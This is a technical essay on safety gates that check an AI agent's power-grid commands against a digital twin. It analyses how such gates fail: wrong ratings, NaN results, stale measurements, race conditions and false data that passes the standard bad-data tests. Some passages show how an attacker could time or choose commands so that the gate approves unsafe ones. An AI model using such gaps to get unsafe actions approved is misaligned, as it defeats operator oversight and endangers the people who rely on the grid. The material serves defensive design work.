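On 14 buses, even the N-1 check would take only about 5 milliseconds, for 25 extra DC solutions at Rafy's median of 0.18 milliseconds per decision. But a mid-sized utility has about 1,000 buses and a large transmission operator about 10,000, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026). A 10,000-bus network has at least as many lines, so the N-1 check needs 10,000 solutions or more. If each took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 17 minutes to check a single command. The cases are independent, so a hundred processors could finish in about ten seconds, which is acceptable for planned switching but not for an emergency.

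### Wrong numbers in a correct model

Suppose the true rating of every line in the three-bus grid is 80 MW, but the twin lists it as 100 MW. Load and generation are both 90 MW, and no line carries more than 60 MW, so nothing looks wrong. The agent proposes to open line 1–3. The gate predicts 90 MW on lines 1–2 and 2–3 and releases the command, which overloads both lines by 10 MW.

Rafy ran an experiment to measure how often the gate makes this kind of mistake. The gate kept its original model, while the program that judged whether a command was truly unsafe used altered values. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random percentage $u_b$, drawn separately for each bus from the range $-\delta$ to $+\delta$. In the other version, every line's true rating was lower than the modelled one by the same share:

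$$p_b^{\text{true}}=p_b^{\text{measured}}(1+u_b),\qquad R_k^{\text{true}}=(1-\delta)\,R_k^{\text{model}}.$$

Each version used 1,000 proposals and four values of $\delta$. The table gives the unsafe approval rate, the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of error, $\delta$ | Random errors in load measurements | Ratings uniformly overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
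| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors do less harm than rating errors because they partly cancel. Suppose a line supplies nine customers of 10 MW each. If each load is off by a random amount of up to 20 percent, the error in the total has a standard deviation of $0.2\times 90/\sqrt{27}$, or about 3.5 MW, and half the time the line carries less than the gate's model shows. But if the line's real rating is 20 percent below the 100 MW in the model, the line always has 20 MW less room.

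The cancellation depends on independent errors, but real errors often share a cause. If every load in the three-bus grid were 10 percent above its measured value, all flows would be 10 percent higher, which has the same effect as a true rating 9 percent below the modelled one. After the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US and Ontario, investigators found that the models then in use had underestimated the reactive load, according to *Power System Model Validation* (2010) by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The load column of the table is therefore probably optimistic. The ratings column may be pessimistic, since engineers are unlikely to get every rating wrong by the same share. But a hot, windless day lowers the true ratings of all overhead lines in a region together, and a gate that uses fixed ratings would not account for this.

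Rafy excluded trials in which the altered grid was already outside its limits before the command. At 20 percent error, this left 954 trials with load errors and 841 with rating errors. The exclusion makes sense for measuring the gate's own errors, but in the 159 of 1,000 rating trials it removed, the grid was outside its true limits before the agent acted, and the gate's model would not have shown it.

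The gate refused no safe commands at any error level. For errors in ratings, the test's design guaranteed this, because lowering the true limits can only make more commands unsafe. For errors in loads, the result is empirical and may hold only because the refused commands were far over the limit.

The unsafe approval rate also depends on which commands the agent proposes. An attacker who knows that the ratings are 20 percent too high can choose commands that load a line to between 80 and 100 percent of its listed rating. The gate will release all of them unless they violate some other limit, so the unsafe approval rate can exceed 30 percent. Safety margins would help, but they would also make the gate refuse some safe commands.

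The experiment did not vary impedances or control settings. If an impedance in the model is wrong, the gate will mispredict how power divides between paths. If line 1–3 had half its modeled reactance, it would carry 80 percent of the power instead of two thirds. At a load of 130 MW, the gate would predict 87 MW on the line when the true flow was 104 MW. Measured flows can reveal this error on a well-instrumented transmission grid, but distribution grids have fewer instruments and poorer records. Control settings are harder to check because they may have no visible effect until a disturbance.

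### From the equations to the program

The proposition is about equations, but the program that decides whether the breaker opens solves them only approximately. An AC solver refines its answer in rounds and stops once the remaining imbalance at every bus is below some tolerance. It may therefore compute a flow of 99.95 MW when the exact solution is slightly above 100 MW. Engineers can correct for this by lowering the program's limit by the largest error the solver can make. That error is usually tiny, but near voltage collapse a small imbalance can leave a large error in the voltage. Rounding error rarely matters on its own because computers normally keep about 16 significant digits, but near-zero impedances can magnify it.

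Unit errors are more dangerous. Many grid programs express power in units of 100 MW, so a line's rating of 100 MW is entered as 1.0. If someone enters 100 instead, the program allows 10,000 MW on that line and never refuses a command for overloading it.

A failed calculation can also cause the gate to release a command without a valid check. When a solver breaks down, it may return a special value called "not a number", for which the test "flow > 100" is false in standard computer arithmetic. A gate that refuses commands only when it finds a violation will therefore release the command. A gate that releases commands only after confirming that each flow is at most 100 will refuse it, even though the two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

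Rafy's main experiment could not have caught a rating in the wrong unit, because its safety labels relied on the same ratings. Rafy also ran seven unit tests on functions including base-case flows, split-network detection and critical-load limits. As the paper describes them, none covers line ratings or a failed solution. A stronger test would compare the gate with a second program that a different team wrote from the same specification.

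### Two blackouts that the models missed

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructed the event and simulated it with the standard models of the time. A 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 MW had sagged close to a tree and disconnected. Its power shifted to other lines, loading some to 115 percent of their ratings. About five minutes later two more lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary hydro plant began to disconnect one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power then swung between regions in growing oscillations until the main link to California disconnected.

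The simulation showed a stable grid in which the oscillations died away. Voltages did not decline, and the frequency fell by only 60 percent of the recorded amount. To match the recordings, Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes:

- They built a detailed model of the direct-current link between the Pacific Northwest and southern California, including its controls.
- They added automatic generation control, which such simulations usually left out.
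- They removed the response of large steam turbines to falling frequency, because many of these plants did not respond in practice.
- They represented the voltage controls of hydro plants on the lower Columbia River.
- They replaced part of the simplified load with electric motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

The standard models had thus left out some physics and got other parts wrong. Operators had also used them to set limits on how much power the main links could carry. After the outage, NERC reports, operators cut the limit from 4,800 to 3,200 MW on the California–Oregon link and from 3,100 to 2,000 MW on the direct-current link. A gate with the old limits could have predicted every flow perfectly and still released commands that put the grid at risk. Because such limits come from earlier simulations, a gate that uses them depends on the model behind those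 simulations as well as its own.

Britain's outage of 9 August 2019 began when lightning struck a transmission line in Hertfordshire. Protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm suddenly lost 737 MW, the Little Barford gas plant lost 641 MW in stages over about a minute and a half, and many small generators on local networks disconnected. Relays then cut off 1.15 million customers to stop the fall in frequency.

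Hornsea's owners had submitted simulation studies in which the wind farm met the rules for staying connected during faults, and the system operator had accepted them, according to ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Nobody had yet completed the required check of the model against test results. During the real fault, the turbines' controls responded wrongly to the dip in voltage. Reactive power oscillated until the turbines' own protection disconnected them, as Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains. Ørsted, which operates the farm, attributed this to a poorly damped electrical resonance and updated the control software the next day. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, criticizes the system operator for relying heavily on the farm's self-certification and for its limited understanding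 of the farm's controls.

The outage also shows the limits of an N-1 check. ESO counted three simultaneous events, with a combined loss of 1,528 MW, when it had reserves for a single loss of 1,000 MW. But even one event could have exceeded those reserves that day. Ofgem found that a fault on a different double-circuit line would have removed at least 1,600 MW, including the small generators that would have disconnected in response. An N-1 check that removes only the faulted line and the power stations behind it would miss most of this effect.

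Load shedding had a smaller effect than a simple model would predict. The relays disconnected 892 MW of net demand, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem infers that roughly 550 MW of small generation went offline at the same time. In TwinGridShield's twin, demand would have fallen by the full 892 MW, about two and a half times the actual drop.

### Checking the model against the grid

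To validate a grid model, engineers take a recorded disturbance, set the model to the conditions just before it, simulate the event and compare the result with the recordings. NERC reports that engineers needed nearly a year to build the initial power-flow model for the 1996 outage and another six months to get a good match. Western utilities then had to test every generator larger than 10 MW. Some models had the wrong type of control system, and others included stabilizing equipment that was out of service.

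A model that reproduces one event may still fail on the next. After a poorly damped oscillation in August 2000, engineers had to correct the western model again. In 2001 they deliberately disconnected generators at two large dams and found that many thermal plants did not help to restore the frequency. In 2004 the model reproduced the frequency after a disturbance reasonably well, but it overstated the reactive output of the generators at the Palo Verde nuclear plant by almost 50 percent. NERC therefore recommends fitting a model to many different conditions instead of a single event. Load models may never be as accurate as generator models. Kosterev (2013) writes in *System Model Validation* that engineers can tune load models to explain past events, but that these models predict future behaviour only in principle and not in detail. Allen and Kosterev (2013) point out in *Use of PMUs for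 System Model Validation* that models also drift from the real grid as equipment changes and small discrepancies add up.

Wind farms, solar plants and batteries make this work more urgent. They connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a fault depends largely on software, so a software update can immediately make a validated model wrong. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved new NERC standards on verifying generator models and validating system models that include inverters. NERC has also drafted a guideline that covers checks of the plant as built, commissioning tests and later validation of the model. A draft white paper on validating equipment models was open for comment until 3 September. A related project on more detailed simulation of inverters' fast electrical behaviour was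 on hold in August.

Large electronic loads now cause similar problems. Henry reports that on 22 July 2026, data centres in the utility Dominion's area reduced their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts after protection had cleared a fault as expected. A twin that treats load as constant would have predicted almost no change in demand. NERC's proposed standards for large computing sites would require their owners to supply models and update the data at least every 13 months.

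A gate could produce some validation data by comparing each prediction with measurements taken after the command. Consistent differences would suggest wrong impedances or missing losses in the model. But the failures of 1996 and 2019 appeared only under stress, and thousands of accurate predictions on quiet days are little evidence that the model is accurate under stress.

### Commands that are safe one at a time

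Even with an exact twin, the gate can approve a series of commands that leaves the grid unable to handle a small rise in load. Suppose the load at bus 3 is 100 MW, of which a small steam plant at the same bus supplies 10. The agent opens line 1–3, and the gate approves because the remaining lines carry 90 MW and their limit is 100. The agent then shuts down the steam plant. The lines now carry exactly 100 MW, so the gate approves again. Either command alone would have left spare capacity, but after both, a 5 MW rise in load overloads the lines. The steam plant needs hours to restart, and TwinGridShield has no command for closing a line. The agent can only disconnect customers, and the gate may block that if the load is critical.

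Limits on load shedding have a similar weakness if the gate counts only what the current command disconnects. Ten commands that each cut 5 percent of the remaining load remove 40 percent in total. The gate has to track how much load is already off.

Looking several steps ahead would help, but the computing time grows quickly. With 50 possible commands at each step, there are 125,000 sequences of three, and checking the last state of each would take more than 20 seconds at TwinGridShield's speed on a 14-bus grid. A faster rule, similar to that of Eichelbeck and colleagues' microgrid gate, is to release a command only if the gate can find at least one safe way out of the resulting state.

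The 1996 outage included a sequence of this kind without any learned agent. After the McNary generators disconnected, automatic generation control raised the output of other plants to restore the balance. Much of the replacement power came from plants farther from the California link, which put more stress on the lines and made the oscillations worse. Each adjustment was correct by the controller's formula. A twin has to include such automatic responses because they change the grid after the gate makes its prediction.

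Commands from different agents can also conflict. At 90 MW, opening either line 1–3 or line 1–2 alone is safe, because one path from the generator to bus 3 remains. If two agents propose these commands at the same moment and separate gates check them against the same snapshot, both gates approve and bus 3 loses power. A single gate that handles one command at a time and updates the state in between would avoid this, but neighbouring operators may each have their own gate.

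*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), describes the RAND simulations in which performance slipped as more operators used AI. The simulations model a more abstract kind of interaction, in which the operators are companies that generate power or buy it for customers, and each chooses how much to produce or consume. Performance is a score that combines the companies' costs and benefits with a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. Companies with AI could choose any possible amount, while the others could choose only amounts close to their current one. Both occasionally made bad choices at random. The score rose and stayed high when few companies used AI, but as more used it, more runs dropped to a worse outcome.

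The paper attributes the decline to AI users' rare mistakes, which could be very large and which the next players often could not compensate for. Operators without AI made only small moves, so their mistakes were easy to correct. RAND's article for general readers instead attributes the decline to confusion among operators without AI.

This is weak evidence about real grids. The paper is not peer reviewed, Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their game contains no line overloads or cascades. Only one of the four AI capabilities they tried caused the decline; faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger preference for the best option did not. When they restricted AI users to small moves too, the decline disappeared, but the score settled lower than in the best runs with a few unrestricted AI users. A gate could similarly limit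 how far one command may change a generator's output, but this would also slow useful responses in an emergency.

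## How fresh must the measurements be?

A gate with a perfect network model can still release a dangerous command if its measurements are old. Rafy excludes outdated line statuses from the formal guarantee and writes that field use would require freshness checks, but did not test any. In each trial, the gate checked one command against one snapshot, with no delay between the check and the command's effect. On a real grid, time passes between taking a measurement and the moment the command based on it takes effect. This interval, the measurement age, is the quantity to control.

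### From the sensor to the breaker

Suppose an instrument at bus 3 of the three-bus grid measures the load, and the gate uses the reading to decide whether to open line 1–3. The table adds up the delays. The polling interval and the estimator's cycle come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At the time, control centres exchanged real-time data every 2 to 4 seconds, and MISO, which coordinated the grid in much of the American Midwest, usually ran its state estimator every five minutes. The other values are illustrative assumptions.

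| Step | Shortest (s) | Average (s) | Longest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instrument samples and filters the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The reading ages until the next poll | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The reading travels to the control centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The state estimator computes a solution | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The solution ages until a new one replaces it | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| The gate checks the command | 1 | 1 | 1 |
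| The command travels to the substation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The breaker opens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 14.6 | 166.6 | 318.6 |

The estimator's cycle accounts for almost all of the longest delay. Making the gate a thousand times faster would save one second, while running the estimator every minute would save four minutes in the worst case. The last step can also be slow for a generator. A steam plant that can adjust its output by 5 MW a minute needs ten minutes to deliver a 50 MW change, and grid conditions keep shifting in the meantime.

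Other instruments are much faster or much slower. Phasor measurement units record voltages and currents with their angles and timestamp each reading from a satellite clock. They typically send 30 or 60 readings a second, which arrive within a fraction of a second. Smart meters typically record consumption every 15 to 60 minutes and send it in batches, often hours later. A utility can also request a reading. One meter usually responds within a few seconds to about a minute, but thousands of requests at once take much longer because the meters share a slow network.

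Faster instruments do not help a gate that still waits for a five-minute estimator. Shamseldein's flow check avoids the wait by starting from measured flows. But because no estimator first compares the readings with each other, a single faulty instrument can make the check give a wrong result.

### How old is too old?

Let $f$ be the flow that the gate predicts on a line after the command, $R$ the line's rating and $r$ the fastest credible rate at which that flow could rise. If the measurements have age $A$ when the command takes effect, the true flow is at most $f+rA$. The line is therefore within its rating if

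$$f+rA\le R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad A\le\frac{R-f}{r}.$$

The maximum age of the measurements is the headroom divided by the fastest credible rate of change. In the three-bus grid with a load of 90 MW, opening line 1–3 puts 90 MW on each of the other two lines and leaves 10 MW of headroom. If the load can rise by 2 MW a minute, the measurements may be at most five minutes old when the breaker opens.

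The headroom has to be the amount left after the command. Before the switching, line 1–3 carries 60 MW and takes two thirds of any increase in load, so its 40 MW of headroom would last 30 minutes. A gate that used the 30-minute figure would accept data up to six times as old as it should.

The rule ensures only that the line is within its rating when the command takes effect. If the load keeps rising at 2 MW a minute, the line will overload five minutes after the measurement even if the breaker opened after one minute. Someone has to be able to respond before that happens. If a response takes time $T$, the limit becomes

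$$A\le\frac{R-f}{r}-T.$$

With three minutes for operators to bring up a generator at bus 3, only two minutes remain for the measurement age.

No fixed age limit suits every command. At a load of 98 MW, the same switching leaves 2 MW of headroom, and the age limit falls from five minutes to one, even before allowing for a response. If a factory at bus 3 could add 10 MW in a minute, the age limit would also be one minute at a load of 90 MW. The gate therefore has to compute an age limit for every line and every other written limit, and use the shortest.

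The rule doesn't cover sudden events. Suppose a fault disconnects line 2–3 one second after the snapshot. Opening line 1–3 then blacks out bus 3, however much headroom there was. The gate can cancel all pending approvals as soon as a breaker change is reported, but it has no protection in the seconds before the report arrives. An N-1 check of the grid as it would be after the command covers much of this gap, because a grid that passes can tolerate one outage that has not yet been reported.

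### Averages and slow inputs

The average age in the table, 167 seconds, is well below the five-minute limit, but the longest is 319 seconds. If commands arrive at random moments in the estimator's cycle, about 5.5 percent of them take effect on data more than five minutes old, or about 16 a day for an agent that issues 288 commands a day. Few of these would cause an overload, since the load rarely rises at its fastest credible rate, but the gate's guarantee would not cover any of them. An attacker could also time a proposal to arrive just before the next estimate.

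A prediction usually combines many readings of different ages. If $r_i$ is the fastest rate of change of input $i$, $A_i$ its age and $s_i$ the share of its change that appears on the line, the condition becomes

$$\sum_i s_i r_i A_i\le R-f.$$

Suppose 70 MW of the load at bus 3 was measured at a substation one minute ago, and the other 20 MW at a factory whose meter last reported 15 minutes ago. If each load could have risen by 1 MW a minute since then, the substation load could be up by 1 MW and the factory load by 15 MW. The factory's increase alone would exceed the 10 MW of headroom, so polling the substation more often would not help. When loads can rise at similar rates, the oldest reading determines whether the gate can release the command.

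A value can be recalculated often from measurements that update more slowly. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports* describes a compliance case in which a grid operator calculated its area control error every two seconds, although a few field units reported less often than every six seconds. Reviewers found only a minimal risk, partly because the slow readings caused no noticeable error in the result. The same delay could matter more for a line close to its rating.

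More frequent reporting can also make data older. Communications engineers study this under the name age of information, the time since the creation of the newest reading that has arrived. Take a link that needs one second on average to handle a message, with random arrivals and handling times. If messages use a share $\rho$ of its capacity and wait in order, the average age in seconds is

$$1+\frac{1}{\rho}+\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}.$$

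When the link runs at 10 percent of capacity, the average age of a reading is 11 seconds, because new readings are rare. At 50 percent it is 3.5 seconds, and at 90 percent it rises to about 10 seconds, because fresh readings queue behind old ones. Regular polling keeps readings fresher than this random model does, but queues still form when a disturbance makes many devices report at once. A link that feeds a gate should discard an old reading when a newer one from the same instrument is waiting.

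### Between the check and the command

Computer security researchers call this kind of flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks that a condition holds, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. On a grid, other commands often cause such changes.

Separate gates that share a snapshot can approve two commands that are safe alone but together cut off bus 3. A single gate can make the same mistake if it reuses an old snapshot. At a load of 90 MW, either line 1–3 or line 2–3 can open safely on its own:

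| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The state estimator produces a solution with all three lines closed |
| 12:00:10 | The gate releases a command to open line 1–3 |
| 12:00:13 | Line 1–3 opens |
| 12:00:40 | The agent proposes to open line 2–3, and the gate checks it against the 12:00:00 solution |
| 12:00:43 | Line 2–3 opens and bus 3 loses power |

The measurements were less than a minute old, within the five-minute limit. But that limit was based on gradual changes in load, and the gate itself had changed the network.

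The simplest remedy is to allow one command at a time in each area and release the next only when new measurements confirm the effect of the last. With an estimator that runs every five minutes, this would limit the agent to about 12 commands an hour. The gate could instead update its copy of the grid as soon as it releases a command. But breakers sometimes fail to move, so the gate would have to check that the next command is safe whether or not the unconfirmed one took effect. With three unconfirmed commands there are eight combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,024.

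An area must also include every line whose flow the command noticeably changes. If some of those lines belong to a neighbouring operator, as they may, the two operators' gates need a shared lock. The lock does not stop automatic generation control or protection relays, which keep acting while the gate waits.

### Putting an expiry time on approvals

An age limit works only if each measurement has a timestamp showing when it was taken. The instrument should add this timestamp. If the control centre adds it on arrival, a reading that spent four minutes in a queue looks new. The instrument's clock must also match the gate's. If it runs three minutes ahead, a four-minute-old reading appears to be one minute old. The gate should subtract the largest likely clock error from the age limit and treat a timestamp in the future as a fault.

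Each approval should carry an expiry time. If the measurements date from 12:00:00 and the limit is five minutes, the breaker has to open by 12:05:00. In the table, delivery takes 2 seconds and opening the breaker takes another 0.1, so the control centre should not send the command after about 12:04:57. The substation has to check the expiry time too, because a message can get stuck on the way and arrive ten minutes later. Old breaker controls can't read an expiry time, but a small gateway in front of them could reject late commands.

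The gate can also repeat its check with the latest data just before execution. Many control systems already send switching commands in two steps. The first message selects a breaker, and the second operates it after the device has confirmed the selection. The gate could re-check between the two messages. If the breaker then opens three seconds later, a load rising by 2 MW a minute would change by only 0.1 MW in that time. Mashima and colleagues' substation gateway works on a similar principle. Repeating the check against the same five-minute-old estimate would add almost nothing.

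### When readings are missing, frozen or suspect

A broken communication link may leave the last reading on the screen, and nothing about the number reveals that it is old. The gate needs rules for this and other data faults:

| Fault | How the gate can detect it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reading | No new message arrives when expected | Let the estimator infer the value from other instruments, and refuse the command if it cannot |
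| Frozen reading | The source timestamp stops advancing, or a measured flow stays exactly the same over many polls | Treat the reading as missing |
| Suspect reading | The device sets a quality flag, the value is out of range, or it disagrees with the estimate | Exclude it and solve again, and refuse if the remaining readings cannot settle the question |
| Manually entered value | The control system flags it | Accept it only with a time of observation, and apply the usual age limit |
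| Failed state estimate | The program finds no solution, or the overall mismatch is too large | Refuse commands that depend on it, and use the previous estimate only until its age limit |

Breaker positions require extra care because a closed breaker can correctly report the same position for months, whereas a measured flow normally fluctuates a little. Only a regular message from the device can distinguish an unchanged position from a dead link.

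The gate should apply these rules only to the readings that affect the proposed command. Otherwise one failed meter in a remote area would block every command on the grid. This is difficult when a single state estimator covers a whole region, because one wrong line status can stop the estimator from finding any solution.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the day of the blackout that cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, MISO's state estimator had this problem. At about 12:15 it produced a solution with an unacceptably large error. A 230-kilovolt line in Indiana was out of service, but the estimator's model still included it because the program did not yet receive that line's status automatically. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. But to find the cause of the error, he had switched off the trigger that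 ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before he went to lunch.

Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the trigger, but the estimator failed again because the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and disconnected at 14:02. The line was in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and its status was not linked either. A MISO operator wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service, so the engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line closed. At about 15:29, the operator called the neighbour and learned that the line was out of service. The estimator and the N-1 analysis were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

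The investigators found that losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows or voltages around Cleveland and Akron, where the blackout began. The line mattered only because its wrong status disabled the estimator. A gate that kept using the 13:00 solution would have treated a generator rated at 597 MW as still connected after it disconnected at 13:31. By 15:05, when the Harding–Chamberlin line also failed, the solution would have been more than two hours old. An age limit of a few minutes would have stopped the gate from approving commands based on that solution, but it would not have supplied a current estimate of the grid's state.

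The utility FirstEnergy had a different failure. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and no further alarms reached its operators. The control system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and others, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realized the system was impaired. When the neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy had no record of the disconnection. The operators discounted such warnings based on their outdated picture of the grid.

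A gate that read the measurements directly might have avoided this error. A gate that cancels approvals only when it receives a breaker alarm would not have, because it would have left them in place when no alarm arrived. Such a gate therefore needs a separate signal that the alarm software is still running, and should stop releasing commands when that signal disappears.

Some of the slower data shared between companies had no deadline. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that owners could decide how quickly to report line outages to a data exchange that some control centres used to update their network models. Some owners reported immediately after an event, and others once a day.

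### What the rules require

NERC discussed the 2003 blackout report in its petition for two standards on real-time data. TOP-010-1, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, applies to transmission operators and to balancing authorities, which match supply and demand in an area. IRO-018-1(i), *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, places similar duties on organizations such as MISO that oversee a wider region.

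Both standards require a procedure with criteria for data quality, a way to show operators the data's quality, and steps for working with data suppliers to fix problems. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators also need criteria for the quality of their analysis, such as whether a state estimate converged. All of these organizations must have a monitor that notifies operators if the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor must keep working when the alarm processor stalls, a protection FirstEnergy lacked.

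Neither standard sets a numerical age limit. The technical rationale suggests that operators check for analog data "not updated within a predetermined time period", but lets them choose the period. The closest requirement is in NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, or BAL-005-1, which requires operators to design their systems to collect the data for area control error at least every six seconds. This governs how often the system collects data but does not limit the total delay before a command takes effect. The same standard requires flags for missing or invalid data and at least 99.5 percent availability of the system that calculates the error, which permits about 44 hours of outage a year. An operator that cannot calculate the error for more than 30 minutes must notify its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of the start of the problem.

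These rules are written for control rooms where a person can look at a flagged value and telephone a neighbouring control room. A utility could collect data every six seconds, flag every bad reading and still let a gate approve commands using a state estimate that is five minutes old. The utility would have to set its own age limits for automatic approval.

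## What if the agent and the gate share the same false evidence?

Fresh measurements can still be false. In the three-bus grid, an estimate that puts the load at bus 3 too low can lead the gate to approve opening line 1–3 even though the other two lines will overload. If the agent relies on the same estimate, the gate's approval adds nothing to the agent's judgment, because the same readings would lead both to accept the command whatever the true load was.

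In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas makes this argument about gates such as TwinGridShield. Xia calls it a "shared-evidence failure" when an unsafe command gets through because a measurement or record behind the decision is wrong. An attacker or a clerical mistake may have caused the error, and it is often impossible to tell which from the data. Xia therefore proposes a gate that collects some of its own evidence, and Xia tests this gate in a simulation of a local network with many solar plants.

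### Checks that fail together

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose an agent and a gate each misjudge 1 percent of unsafe commands. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about 1 unsafe command in 10,000. But if half of each one's mistakes come from bad data that both use, both are wrong about at least 1 in 200. Safety engineers call such shared failures common-cause failures.

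Programs written separately to do the same job can still fail together, which weakens the independent checks that software engineers once hoped to get by taking a majority vote among them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In a million random tests, 23 of the programs were each correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the failures had been independent.

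About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since the shared faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places.

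Supporters of majority voting attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. They had tested one small program and never concluded that the method was useless. A recent repeat suggests that they were right both to reject the assumption that programs fail independently and not to dismiss the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same interceptor program with different models and in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening had 429 joint failures in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

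A second gate program from a separate team is therefore worth having, but it does not multiply the reliability of the first. Testing cannot easily determine how much reliability it adds. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures for software that must almost never fail.

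False measurements are a more basic problem. In both experiments, the inputs were correct and the failures came from mistakes in the programs. If the measured load is 90 MW but the actual load is 110 MW, two flawless programs will produce the same wrong answer.

### Why tests for bad data can miss false readings

State estimators already include tests for faulty readings. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) describes the two standard ones. The estimator minimizes the sum of squared mismatches between the readings and the estimated state, each scaled by the instrument's expected error. The chi-square test raises an alarm if that sum is too large to be explained by chance. The largest-normalized-residual test finds the reading that fits worst. If the misfit exceeds a threshold, the program removes that reading and estimates the state again.

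Both tests detect disagreement, so they need measurements that overlap. Suppose a meter with an expected error of 1 MW reads 90 MW for the load at bus 3. The only other information is a forecast of 110 MW, with an expected error of 30 MW. The estimator weights each value by the inverse square of its error, which gives

$$\frac{90/1^2+110/30^2}{1/1^2+1/30^2}\approx 90.02\text{ MW}.$$

The chi-square total is $20^2/(1^2+30^2)\approx 0.44$, far below the alarm threshold of 6.6 for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the meter reads 20 MW too low, the estimate is too low by almost the same amount and neither test detects the error. Adding a second meter of the same accuracy that correctly reads 110 MW raises the total to about 200, which sets off the alarm. But if the second meter has the same error as the first, the alarm does not go off. In general, false readings pass both tests if together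 they describe a grid state that could exist.

Without the forecast, the single meter would be a critical measurement, meaning one without which the estimator cannot determine the state. Its reading always fits the estimate perfectly because there is nothing to compare it with, so the operator has to trust it. Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids*, write that a well-designed system has no critical measurements and that bad-data analysis can always detect errors in the others. The second claim is optimistic, because in the example the forecast makes the meter non-critical by their definition, but a 20 MW error still goes unnoticed.

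Local distribution networks have many nearly critical measurements, because they have few instruments and operators fill the gaps with load forecasts. In Xia's simulated network, when the active power reported by a typical solar plant changed, the estimate moved by about 99 percent of that change, and only the remaining 1 percent showed up as a mismatch.

More instruments would help, but Netto and colleagues cite a price of $40,000 to $180,000 for one installed phasor measurement unit. Estimating the state of a 900-bus transmission grid from these units alone takes at least 300 of them, which would cost $12 million to $54 million. With only 300 units, there may be little overlap for checking one against another.

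### A gate with evidence of its own

In Xia's study, the agent asks to raise the limits on how much power each plant in a group of solar plants may export. Operators set these limits because when solar panels produce more than nearby customers use, power flows back towards the substation and raises the voltage at the panels' end of the line. The command is safe if every voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal after the limits are raised.

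The proposed gate begins like an ordinary one, with an AC power flow and the two tests for bad data. If the command passes, the gate requests voltage readings from a few smart meters, which send their data by a different route from the solar plants. At each meter $j$ it then checks that

$$y_j+\Delta\hat v_j\le V^{\max}+\tau.$$

Here $y_j$ is the meter reading, $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the voltage rise the twin predicts from the command, and $V^{\max}$ is the limit of 1.05. The tolerance $\tau$ was zero in the main tests.

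Suppose bus 3 has a solar plant and a true voltage of 1.040. False data from the plant have lowered the estimate to 1.030, and the command would raise the voltage by 0.014. An ordinary gate predicts 1.044 and approves the command, although the voltage would actually reach 1.054. A smart meter at bus 3 reads 1.041. The new gate adds the rise to this reading instead of the false estimate, gets 1.055 and refuses the command.

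For the check to work, false data must not influence which meters the gate reads. The gate therefore reads the meters where it predicts the largest voltage rise, which depend mainly on the command and the network records. If it picked the places with the highest estimated voltage instead, an attacker could hide the spot that is about to exceed the limit by lowering the estimate there. The gate also predicts the rise from the export caps set by the operator, not from the output that the plants report, because false reports could make the predicted rise too small.

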